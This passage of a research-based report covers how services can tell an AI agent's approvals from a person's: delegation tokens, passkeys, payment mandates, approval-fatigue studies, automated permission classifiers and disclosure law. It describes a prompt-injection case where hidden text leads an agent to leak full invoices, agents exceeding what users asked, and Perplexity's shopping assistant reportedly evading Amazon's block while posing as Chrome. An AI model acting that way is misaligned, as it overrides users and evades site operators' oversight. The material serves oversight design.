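Even so, the record is much better than one that shows only Ben's name. The project's maintainers would know that an agent, acting with Ben's permission, had approved the correction. They could accept an agent's approval for documentation and ask for a person's approval elsewhere, much as an administrator can now choose which files Copilot may approve. They could not make that choice if the log showed only Ben's name, because they could not tell the agent's approval from his own.

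### Turning the idea into a standard

Current login standards work fairly well when one organisation controls both the agent and the services it uses, according to the whitepaper edited by Tobin South, who also led the work on authenticated delegation. A company can issue identities to its agents, set their permissions centrally and remove them when they are no longer needed. The standards work less well when an agent from one organisation uses another's services, because the second organisation may have no reliable way to check the identity the first assigned. Ben's agent is in that position if it comes from a consumer AI company and works on a project hosted somewhere else.

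Agents that serve a whole team create another difficulty. South writes that no popular protocol supports an agent acting for several people with different permissions. A token has one subject, but an agent in a shared chat may take instructions from both Ana and Ben. If the agent then approves a change, naming either of them as the subject could misrepresent who asked for what, and separation of duties depends on recording that correctly.

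The OpenID Foundation's community group on AI and identity, which compiled the whitepaper, returned to these problems in March 2026. In a response to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the OpenID Foundation (2026) described a gap between what people expect of these systems and what developers have implemented, and said it would focus on closing that gap.

The IETF, the standards body behind Web Bot Auth, has received several proposals. The most developed, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), largely combines existing standards. Its six authors work at companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta. Every agent would have exactly one stable identifier and short-lived credentials, which the language model inside the agent could not access. A prompt injection therefore could not trick the model into revealing the credentials, but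 it might still lead the agent to misuse them.

Their draft also requires each log entry to record, among other things, the agent, the person or system it acted for, the resource, the requested action, the decision and the time. Organisations must store the entries in a way that would reveal tampering. If a code host followed these rules, the log entry for an approval by Ben's agent would name both Ben and the agent from the start.

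Kasselman and colleagues, however, don't put the agent's name where the sample token does. They put the person in "sub" and the agent in "client_id", a field that identifies the software that requested the token. A service that checked only for an "act" field might therefore attribute the agent's action to Ben. Another problem is that "client_id", in its older use, may identify a product used by millions of people rather than the particular agent that sent the request. In the April draft of *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) takes up the inconsistency in how agents are identified. He observes that existing standards supply useful parts, including the "act" field, but no consistent way to represent who is acting for whom across different kinds of token.

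Other drafts focus on consent. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Senarath, 2025) proposed that an access request should specify the agent, so that the user explicitly consents to that agent's actions. A later version, by Thilina and Dissanayaka, has expired. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026) would combine evidence of the user's consent with a record of multi-step delegation. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) has similar aims but defines no new fields, which might make it easier to adopt.

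Recording what the person wanted is harder than recording a name. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) argue in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* that existing audit systems often capture isolated events and do not consistently show delegation or the user's intent. They want the record to link the intent, the delegation, the permission and the action. For Ben's agent, this record might include his original instruction to keep the review list short. An auditor could then see that he had asked for speed and said nothing about Ana's change.

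Kasselman and colleagues also say that when someone clicks "yes" in an agent's own window, the agent must still get a grant from the authorisation server before treating the click as permission. The server could, for instance, send a request to the person's phone. They acknowledge in the draft that the existing protocol for such requests does not fit well when an agent needs confirmation partway through a task.

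All of these documents are proposals. An IETF draft lapses after six months unless its authors renew or replace it, and most of those above were written by individuals without the IETF's formal backing. But an IETF working group adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with a successor in September 2026. The group has therefore agreed to develop the idea, though services don't have to follow it.

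### The case for delegation

People have always acted through others. Assistants answer letters and book travel in executives' names, and companies can act only through people. Banning agents from every account would also take help away from people who cannot easily use websites themselves. If services offered no proper way to delegate, many people would probably give agents their passwords, which leaves the worst record of whether the person or the agent acted.

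South and colleagues explain that, under the law of agency, a person who authorises someone to act for them is called the principal and can be liable for what that representative does. The principal can be liable even for an act they never authorised, if a reasonable outsider would have believed that the representative had the authority. Because of this doctrine, known as apparent authority, a supplier doesn't have to investigate every buyer's instructions.

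It is uncertain how courts will apply these ideas to AI agents. In one dispute, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot had given. The judge disagreed, because the chatbot was part of the airline's own digital infrastructure. The ruling suggests companies will find it hard to deny responsibility for their software, but an airline's chatbot on its own website is a simpler case than a consumer's agent on someone else's website. Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity also raises the question of whether the consumer's permission is enough when the website objects to the agent.

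A signed delegation would leave less for a court to infer from appearances, because it shows which agent Ben authorised, for what and until when. The service can refuse any request that exceeds those limits. If the agent causes harm while staying within them, Ben cannot easily deny involvement.

Naming the agent also makes mistakes easier to repair. Suppose 60 approvals came from Ben's account last month, 25 of them through his agent, and the project then learns that someone had tampered with the agent's instructions. If the log names the agent as well as Ben, the project can recheck just those 25. Otherwise it has to recheck all 60 or rely on Ben to remember which ones went through the agent.

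Ben can also cancel the agent's access and keep working under his own login. Cancellation is less dependable if the agent has passed its authority to others. An agent can restrict what some tokens permit and pass them on without contacting the server that issued them, and that server may be unable to revoke them quickly. South suggests limiting how many times an agent can use a credential, so that an agent with ten uses left can take at most ten more actions, however long cancellation takes.

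These are good reasons to prefer delegation to shared passwords, but agency law determines who is responsible for an act, not whether anyone examined it. A director can let an assistant sign routine orders, and the company will have to pay for them. But if the rules require two directors to examine each order, the assistant's signature does not count as a director's examination, even if a director has promised to take responsibility for it.

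A delegation can preserve that difference by leaving approval out. With a token like the sample, Ben's agent could read, summarise and test Ana's change, and post comments under its own name. Ben would still have to approve the change himself, and the project would have to accept that approval only through a route his agent cannot use.

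## How can an approval be tied to a person who is present and has looked?

If Ben's agent cannot use the route through which he approves code, an approval made that way is evidence that someone physically acted on a device at that moment (user presence). It doesn't show that the person read the code. Keys and signatures can do a lot to establish presence, but attention depends more on how many decisions people face and what they can see when they decide.

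### A channel the agent cannot use

AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a guide for companies that build agents on Amazon's cloud, describes one way to keep approvals separate from the agent's work. When a step needs a person's consent, the agent's workflow pauses and sends a token to a separate approval application. The application shows the proposed action to a reviewer, then uses the token to resume or stop the workflow. The application holds the credentials needed to do this, and the reviewer deals only with the application. If nobody answers in time, the request should go to someone else or the workflow should block the action.

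This protects the approval only if the agent cannot operate the approval application either. If Ben opens it in the browser his agent uses, an approval there is no better evidence than one on the project's own page. Ping Identity, which sells login systems, recommends contacting the person by another route, such as a phone notification, so they never have to give the agent their credentials. It also considers a selfie matched to the person's identity harder for AI to imitate than an emailed code.

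### What a security key reports

A separate channel still needs a way to verify that Ben is the one using it. Many websites now accept a passkey, a digital key stored on a phone, computer or small security key. When Ben uses one, the website sends his device a random challenge. The device prompts him for a touch, a fingerprint or a PIN, then signs the challenge and returns it with a few yes-or-no flags.

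Two of those flags matter here. In W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), the web standard behind passkeys, "user present" means that someone interacted with the device, typically by touching it. Anyone within reach could have done that. "User verified" means that the device also checked something intended to distinguish one user from another, such as a PIN or a fingerprint.

As with X's Face ID checks, verification doesn't tell the website who the person is. Two verified uses of the same passkey indicate the same user, but W3C notes that several people may know the PIN or have enrolled fingerprints on one device. The flags are also only as reliable as whatever sets them, which can be ordinary software on a computer. A website can ask for attestation, which is cryptographic evidence of what kind of device set the flags. A company that issues security keys to its staff can insist on a particular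 model, but a public website that accepts any passkey has less assurance.

Like a solved CAPTCHA, a verification covers only the moment it happens, so Ana's project would need a new one for each approval. The project would also have to check the flags, because a passkey on an account does not show that anyone was present when the passkey was added. If the user has already agreed, the current standard lets a website add a passkey in the background without checking for presence or verifying the user, as PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains* explains.

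### Binding the signature to one action

A random challenge contains nothing about Ana's code, so signing it shows that someone acted without showing what they agreed to. The remedy is to have the device sign a value computed from the action itself:

*signature* = Sign(*k*, *H*(*action*, *challenge*))

Here *k* is Ben's private key and *H* is a hash function. If anyone alters a single character of the code after Ben signs, the hash changes and the signature no longer matches. GitHub's option to cancel approvals after new edits is a simpler version of the same idea. The challenge stops anyone from reusing an old signature.

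*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites research on "approval laundering", in which software carries out a different action from the one a person approved. The paper recommends that the approval screen show the exact tool, file and recipient that a trusted monitor recorded, instead of the agent's description. If any of these changes after the review, the system should check again.

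The signature still depends on the screen showing Ben what he is actually signing. If an agent controls the display, he could read one version and sign another, and the signature would pass verification.

### How the Agent Payments Protocol records presence

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. AP2 requires a "trusted surface", a part of the system that shows the person what they are about to sign. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, no language model may handle the trusted surface's communication or processing.

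In AP2, a purchase needs two signed documents, called mandates. One shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and the other authorises the payment. Both contain a hash of the merchant's signed description of the order, so neither will work for a different order. AP2 records whether a human was present by who signed the final mandates, rather than in a simple yes-or-no field.

| | Person present | Person not present |
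|---|---|---|
| What the person approves | The finished order and its price | Conditions that a later order must meet |
| Who signs the final mandates | The person, through the trusted surface | The agent, with its own key |
| What the merchant checks | The person's signature on this order | The person's earlier signature and whether the order meets the conditions |

For instance, someone might tell an agent to buy a pair of shoes if the price falls below $100. The person signs those conditions, which name the agent's key and should expire as soon as practical. In the sample published in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the permission lasts an hour, and the agent signs for a $199 pair of sneakers 19 seconds after the permission begins. A merchant that is unsure whether an order meets the conditions can refuse to proceed until the person returns and approves it directly.

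The protocol also allows the company that provides the agent to sign with its own key in place of the user's. The merchant then relies on the company's claim that a person approved the order, which is weaker evidence if the company's software made a mistake. The stored mandates and receipts are evidence of what the trusted surface was supposed to display, although AP2 describes them as evidence of what the user "saw".

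Ana's project could use the same distinction, counting an approval as Ben's review when he signs it after seeing her final version. An approval that his agent signs under conditions he set last week would count as the agent's review, and resembles the delegation tokens discussed earlier.

### Separating the requester from the approver

All of this would be of little use if Ana could have an agent write a change and then approve it herself with a valid passkey. GitHub does not let the person who asked Copilot for a change supply the required approval. According to GitHub's May 2026 instructions, that person could approve the change, but the approval would not count. Other GitHub pages ruled out approving it at all. Either way, a project that requires one approval needs a second person.

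To support this rule, GitHub lets the coding agent add code to only one branch, a separate working copy of the project, and prevents it from merging its own work. Each of the agent's contributions lists Copilot as the author and the requester as co-author, and links to a log of the session. A project's maintainers can therefore find out who started a change as well as who approved it.

People can still get around a second approval, sometimes legitimately. GitHub lets a project's owners and administrators merge a change that nobody has approved, which is useful in an emergency but leaves no reviewer to rely on. If the second person has also handed their account to an agent, two people's names can appear on a change that neither has read.

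### Four safeguards on Ana's change

| Safeguard | What it would support | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Approval page on Ben's phone | The approval came from outside the session his agent uses | Who was holding the phone |
| Passkey with user verification | Someone able to unlock Ben's key acted at that moment | Whether others can unlock it, and what they meant to approve |
| Signature covering the final code | The approval applies to this version only | Whether the screen was accurate |
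| Separation of duties | The requester did not also approve the change | Whether the approver formed an independent view |

With all four, the project would have good evidence that someone able to unlock Ben's key had approved this exact version, and that Ben had not requested it. Unlike a personhood credential, none of the four depends on proving that Ben is human in general. But Ben could complete the procedure in three seconds without opening the code.

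### How often people say yes

The best figures on how people respond to an agent's requests come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which in manual mode asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accepted 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). By August, Anthropic put the figure at 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). It did not say how many prompts or users either figure covered, so the difference may not be a trend.

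An acceptance rate of 97% does not by itself show that people have stopped looking. If only one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly careful user could accept 99.9% of all prompts. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work, so they evidently do reject some requests. However, they may reject a plan because they prefer another design, rather than because they have spotted a danger.

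Many users have stopped answering approval prompts. An Anthropic report from February 2026, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), counted sessions in which Claude Code ran without any manual approval. According to notes on the report by jc-aiwiki, the share rose from about 20% among users with fewer than 50 sessions to more than 40% among those with at least 750. Everyone in the sample had signed up after 19 September 2025, so reaching 750 sessions by the end of February would have taken nearly five a day. The experienced group therefore contains only very heavy users, some of whom may have preferred automatic approval from the start.

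The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, about 9% of the time compared with 5% for newer users. This suggests that some had switched from approving each step to watching the work and intervening, which is also a form of oversight. But the log then contains no evidence that a person considered the steps they let through.

Anthropic found that by the summer, 25% of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of filesystem accidents, examined 290 problem reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt had not made clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever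 the script contains. Because the study examined only reports of problems, it doesn't show how often automatic approval causes harm.

### Why a touch does not show judgement

Testing whether people read what they approve requires showing them a dangerous request. Anthropic did this in a trial with 1,053 paid professional testers, who used Claude Code in a test environment. They knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

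The other 910 approved the command. Each was a real person at the keyboard who deliberately pressed a button, so a security key would have confirmed all 910 approvals. W3C defines user consent as agreement that includes reading and understanding the prompt, but a device can detect only the gesture meant to express that agreement.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Part of that drop may be because people with long sessions differed from people with short ones. The testers also had less to lose than developers working on their own systems, and Anthropic has an interest in the result because it offers an automated alternative to these prompts. Even so, people protecting their own work would have to be several times more careful than the testers for prompts like these to be a dependable check.

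People review requests better when reviewing is their whole task. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

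Each volunteer used one of four approval screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

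Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The last screen's advantage over the full log was uncertain (7.9 percentage points after adjustment, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse). Better screens also took about twice as long to use, and reviewers with the best one still approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. In real work, where far fewer than half of requests are dangerous, reviewers would probably be less alert.

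A clearer display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a screen that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident but missed hidden defects, because they ran generic checks that could not reveal them. Asking Ben whether he reviewed a change carefully may not help much either. In a preliminary study of 12 people, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that participants could describe lapses in their oversight but did not necessarily notice them at the time.

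### Fewer prompts

If people stop reading prompts because they see too many, an obvious response is to prompt them only for decisions that matter. AWS recommends letting agents read data without asking, requiring one reviewer for minor changes, and applying stricter approval to payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. Fixed rules should determine which group an action belongs to, because a language model that has read the same untrusted text as the agent might be misled into calling a dangerous action minor.

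Users can also set rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether this protects them. In it, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. In one group, every action needed the person's approval. In a second, a model let eight harmless actions through and sent the other ten to the person. People in the third group set their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

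People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. With the model's help, people answered 10 prompts instead of 18 but blocked 53.9%, so having fewer prompts did not make them noticeably more careful. Those who set their own rules blocked 39.6%. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but mostly said yes when the agent asked. People in this group had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

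Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group later, without random assignment, which weakens the comparison. Eighteen prompts in about 11 minutes may also be too few to tire anyone, so the trial is weak evidence about developers who see hundreds a day. It does show that a prompt at the right moment is not enough, because the model sent all seven unrequested actions for approval and the people it assisted still approved almost half.

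How well a system chooses what to escalate also affects how much people have to review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

### Software that reviews routine actions

Anthropic has gone further and handed most of these decisions to software. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its main paid plans have started in "auto mode" unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. In this mode, a language model acts as a classifier and decides whether to allow each action that could do real damage. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot affect its decision. After the classifier refuses three actions in a row or 20 in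 a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

In the trial with planted commands, the classifier blocked 89% of them. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers stopped only six that it had allowed. The classifier did worse in Anthropic's earlier test, which used real cases. It missed 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what employees wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

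In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that an action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it, for instance because they had asked Claude to "clean up" a change. Interpreting an approval from Ben's account poses much the same problem, since a general instruction is easy to mistake for a specific decision.

The main objection to auto mode is that it takes the person out of most decisions. Anthropic partly conceded this in March, writing that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. It still advises people to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A classifier also makes the same kind of mistake for everyone who uses it, while a thousand human reviewers would make different ones.

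Anthropic replies that constant prompting had already removed the person in practice. The testers' results and the sessions that skip checks entirely make this hard to dispute for routine commands. The company also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Among these, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the trial because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

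The reply works for safety, where it matters little who stops a bad command, but not for a human-only signal. If Ana's project requires a person's review, a classifier that catches 89% of dangerous code is a useful extra check, but its decision should appear in the record under its own name. Automated checks can also weaken the human ones. Each GitHub Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the change looks ready to approve, and a busy reviewer may simply accept it.

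Automation may also shift pressure to the checks that remain. Among business customers, auto mode users produce about 25% more pull requests, according to Anthropic, though they may already have been more productive. If reviewers had no extra time, 25% more changes would leave them 20% less time for each one. Teams also face pressure to drop checks that slow them down. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) says that requiring a person's approval before automated workflows could run on Copilot's code had delayed feedback on the agent's work. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to turn off this requirement, but it remains on by default because the workflows may have access to passwords and other secrets.

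### Asking the approver afterwards

The random check suggested earlier for public comments could also work for approvals. The project would ask each named approver to confirm a few approvals afterward. This interrupts people far less than a prompt for every action, and it can reveal a problem that isn't visible in any single log entry.

Random sampling is good at finding approvals that an agent gives regularly, but it can easily miss rare ones. Suppose, as before, that 60 approvals came from Ben's account last month and his agent gave 25 of them. If the project picked five at random, it would have about a 94% chance of including at least one of the agent's. If the agent had given only one approval, that chance would be about 8%.

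Here too, the request has to reach Ben through a channel that his agent cannot use. Asking him what the change did would reveal more than asking whether he approved it. But a wrong answer would not prove that he hadn't looked. In Hossain and colleagues' trial, reviewers answered 57.1% of comprehension questions correctly with the plainest screen and 81.7% with the best one. Ben also needs to be able to admit, without fear of punishment, that his agent gave an approval. Otherwise, he will have a reason to say that he remembers it.

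Records can help the project decide which approvals to check. AWS advises logging when a reviewer received each request and when they answered, and checking periodically for signs of fatigue. An approval of 400 lines of code four seconds after the request arrived is strong evidence that nobody read them, but a 40-minute delay is much weaker evidence that somebody did, because Ben may have been doing something else.

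Sampling also comes too late to prevent harm. If Ben says on Friday that he never saw Monday's change, the project can undo the change and review it properly, unless the change has already sent customers' data to a stranger or released a payment. For actions like those, the project needs Ben to look at the change before his approval takes effect.

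## What do laws on human oversight and bot disclosure require?

The project's own rules determine whether Ben has to look at Ana's change before it takes effect. For some other decisions, the law requires a person to be involved. Some of these laws require that person to understand the matter, while others require only that someone be present or be named in a record. Disclosure laws instead require operators to be open about using software.

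| Rule | Applies from | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | 25 May 2018 | For certain decisions, a person with real influence over the result |
| California's bot disclosure law | 1 July 2019 | No deception about a bot's identity to make sales or sway elections |
| Strong customer authentication | 14 September 2019 in the EU; enforced for UK online shopping from 14 March 2022 | Two kinds of evidence that the payer is taking part, unless an exemption applies |
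| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | 2 August 2026 | Systems that let people know they are dealing with AI |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | 2 December 2027 for most listed high-risk uses | Competent people who can understand and stop the system |

### People who are able to oversee a system

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, classes certain uses of AI, such as hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement, as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, stay aware that they may trust its output too much, and override or stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

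These articles require more than naming an overseer, but they mostly concern what overseers are able to do. A company could use design documents, training records and a working stop button to show compliance without showing that anybody considered a particular case. The organisation must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. However, as with Ben's approval, a log may show only which account acted.

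The strictest rule covers remote biometric identification, such as when a camera system matches a passer-by's face to a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

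Article 12 requires the system's logs to identify the people who verified each match. The Act's recitals, which explain its provisions, add that having the system record the separate verifications automatically could be sufficient. If two officers had each given an agent their login, the log could contain both names even though neither officer had looked at the match, and nobody could tell from the log that the rule had been broken.

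None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), which took effect on 27 July. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, as the National Law Review explains, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

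### Telling people they are dealing with AI

According to the law firm Cobalt in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI has applied since 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus did not postpone it. Article 50(1) requires the provider, usually the system's developer, to build this disclosure in unless the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonably observant person.

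In July, the European Commission approved guidance on the duty, the *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). Its examples include AI agents, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*, and bots on social networks, according to William Fry's *AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations*. Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, lists four conditions. The software must be an AI system, its purpose must include interacting with people, the communication must be direct, and it must actually be interacting with a person.

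The third condition could exclude many oversight signals. An agent that emails a stranger to ask for work clearly communicates directly with that person, but an agent that clicks "approve" in Ben's account communicates with a website, and Ana only reads the result. Article 50(1) probably does not cover the click, although it might cover a discussion between Ana and the agent about her code.

Article 50 also requires an organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest to disclose that AI produced it, unless the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility. Naming a responsible publisher is easy, but showing that a review took place requires records made at the time, such as an editor's changes to the draft.

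### When a person's involvement counts

The law on nominal human involvement is most developed under the GDPR. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

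The article covers only "solely" automated decisions, so companies have a reason to put a person's name at the end of an automated process. In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection regulators warned that a company cannot escape the rule by "fabricating human involvement". The person reviewing a decision must have the authority and competence to change it and should consider all the relevant data. The regulators also advise companies to record how much a person is involved and at what stage.

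The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this standard to Uber in April 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said that members of a specialist team had reviewed the cases, but it needed evidence that they had influenced the result. The court treated their part in the decisions as little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge they had.

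A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. A human decision at the bank therefore doesn't necessarily take the process outside Article 22.

Since 5 February 2026, the UK's version of the law has defined a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has warned that a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the software and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. Frequent agreement can be innocent, as it can with prompts from a coding agent, so a company would also need evidence such as what the reviewers saw and when they overruled the software.

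If a loan officer let an agent confirm refusals through the officer's account, the log would show human decisions. But the officer would have had no influence on any particular refusal, so a court would probably consider the refusals solely automated. Applicants would have trouble discovering this because the misleading log belongs to the lender.

The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, including Article 22, as part of a wider legislative package. Those changes were still under negotiation when the AI Act amendments took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

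### Showing that the payer took part

Payment law requires evidence that a person took part at the time of the action. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a bank must generally apply strong customer authentication when a customer makes an electronic payment or accesses their account online. The customer must supply at least two independent elements from different categories: something they know (such as a password), something they have (a phone), or something they are (a fingerprint). The UK kept a similar system after leaving the EU.

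For an online payment, the authentication must also apply to a specific amount and payee. The bank has to make the payer aware of both, and changing either invalidates the authentication code. The same principle applies to a signature that covers the final version of Ana's code. Authentication still doesn't show that the payer considered whether the purchase was sensible.

If a customer denies authorising a payment, the bank must prove that it authenticated the payment and recorded it accurately. Even then, its record that someone used the customer's card or login is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment. Customers must also take reasonable steps to protect their security details, so giving a password to an agent could count against them in a dispute.

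An agent can work within this system by preparing an order and leaving the customer to authenticate it. Purchases made while the customer is away are harder to handle. Banks may skip authentication for some payments, including many online payments of up to €30 and repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee. A customer can also authenticate an agreement that lets a merchant collect later payments, as with a subscription. But these arrangements depend on a small sum or a known payee, and an agent looking for cheap shoes may choose both the shop and the price.

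In January 2026, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened a review of AI in retail financial services, led by Sheldon Mills, which included agents that act for consumers. Opening the review didn't change the authentication rules, so until regulators provide a route for agents, a company that wants an agent to buy without its owner present has to rely on existing exemptions or on authentication given in advance.

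### Bot disclosure laws in the United States

California's bot law makes it illegal to use a bot online to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity, if the purpose is to deceive them about a message's content in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote in an election. A clear and conspicuous disclosure protects the operator from liability. The law does not require every bot to identify itself, and it does not mention code reviews, surveys or comments on proposed regulations.

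It also defines a bot as an automated account for which "all or substantially all" of the actions or posts do not come from a person. An unattended account that posts advertisements all day fits this definition. Ben's account probably doesn't, because he still uses it himself, even if his agent gives half of his approvals.

Later state laws depend less on the operator's intent, but they mainly cover businesses dealing with their customers or users:

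- **Utah** has required disclosure since May 2024. Under a 2025 amendment, a business must disclose its use of generative AI if a customer clearly asks, and people in licensed professions must volunteer the information in certain high-risk conversations.
- **Maine** has, since September 2025, barred businesses from using a chatbot in a way that could make a reasonable consumer think they are dealing with a person, unless the business gives clear notice.
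- **California** added a law on companion chatbots in January 2026. Operators must give notice if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, and must remind users they know to be minors at least every three hours.

A customer in Utah who asks whether they are speaking to software is legally entitled to an answer, but Ana has no equivalent right to know whether an approval in Ben's name came from Ben or from software.

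### The US standards agency's work on agent identity

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, is working on records that could answer Ana's question. In February 2026, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for AI agents, proposing a project to demonstrate how existing standards could work in practice. The centre asked how organisations should identify agents, limit their access and record what they do. Two of its questions bear directly on human-only signals: how to link an agent's identity to a human's when a person must authorise an action, and how to trace the action back to that authorisation.

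Later that month, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which covers industry standards, open protocols, and research into agent security and identity. Comments on the concept paper closed on 2 April. The OpenID Foundation's response to NIST, described earlier, dates from the same consultation period.

The concept paper focuses on agents that organisations run in their own systems, where an administrator can require each agent to have an identity. It imposes no legal duties, and NIST's guidance is generally voluntary for private companies. It could still have considerable influence, because software buyers can require compliance in their contracts. However, a website has no such contract with the operators of outside agents that visit it.

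### Amazon v. Perplexity

US courts have begun to consider whether a user's permission lets an agent enter that user's account without identifying itself to the site. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop in a customer's Amazon account, though Amazon had not agreed to this.

Amazon's lawyer set out the company's complaint in a letter to Perplexity (Kaba (2025), in *Demand to Cease and Desist*). In November 2024, Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts it managed, and it agreed to stop. In August 2025, Amazon found the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser using customers' own accounts while appearing to be an ordinary Chrome browser. Amazon says it blocked the assistant, but that Perplexity released a new version within 24 hours that avoided the block. Amazon sued in November 2025.

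#### The arguments

Amazon argues that a business has a right to know when an agent is acting for a customer and to decide whether to serve it. In a statement about Comet, it compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which work openly with restaurants that agree to take part. Kaba adds that the assistant may miss the best price or delivery option, that Perplexity can collect customers' passwords and payment details, and that attackers could manipulate the assistant. Amazon cannot monitor these risks if agents hide what they are.

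Perplexity called Amazon's legal threat an attack on user choice and accused Amazon of "bullying" (Insurance Journal, 2025). According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Perplexity also argued that Amazon was trying to suppress a competing product that undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling. An assistant that goes straight to the item its user wants bypasses sponsored products.

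The dispute was about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation. It relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 case in which the court found a company's access unauthorised because it kept entering Facebook accounts after Facebook had told it to stop. Perplexity replied that its computers never contacted Amazon's, and that any intent to enter an account belonged to the user who instructed the assistant.

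#### The rulings

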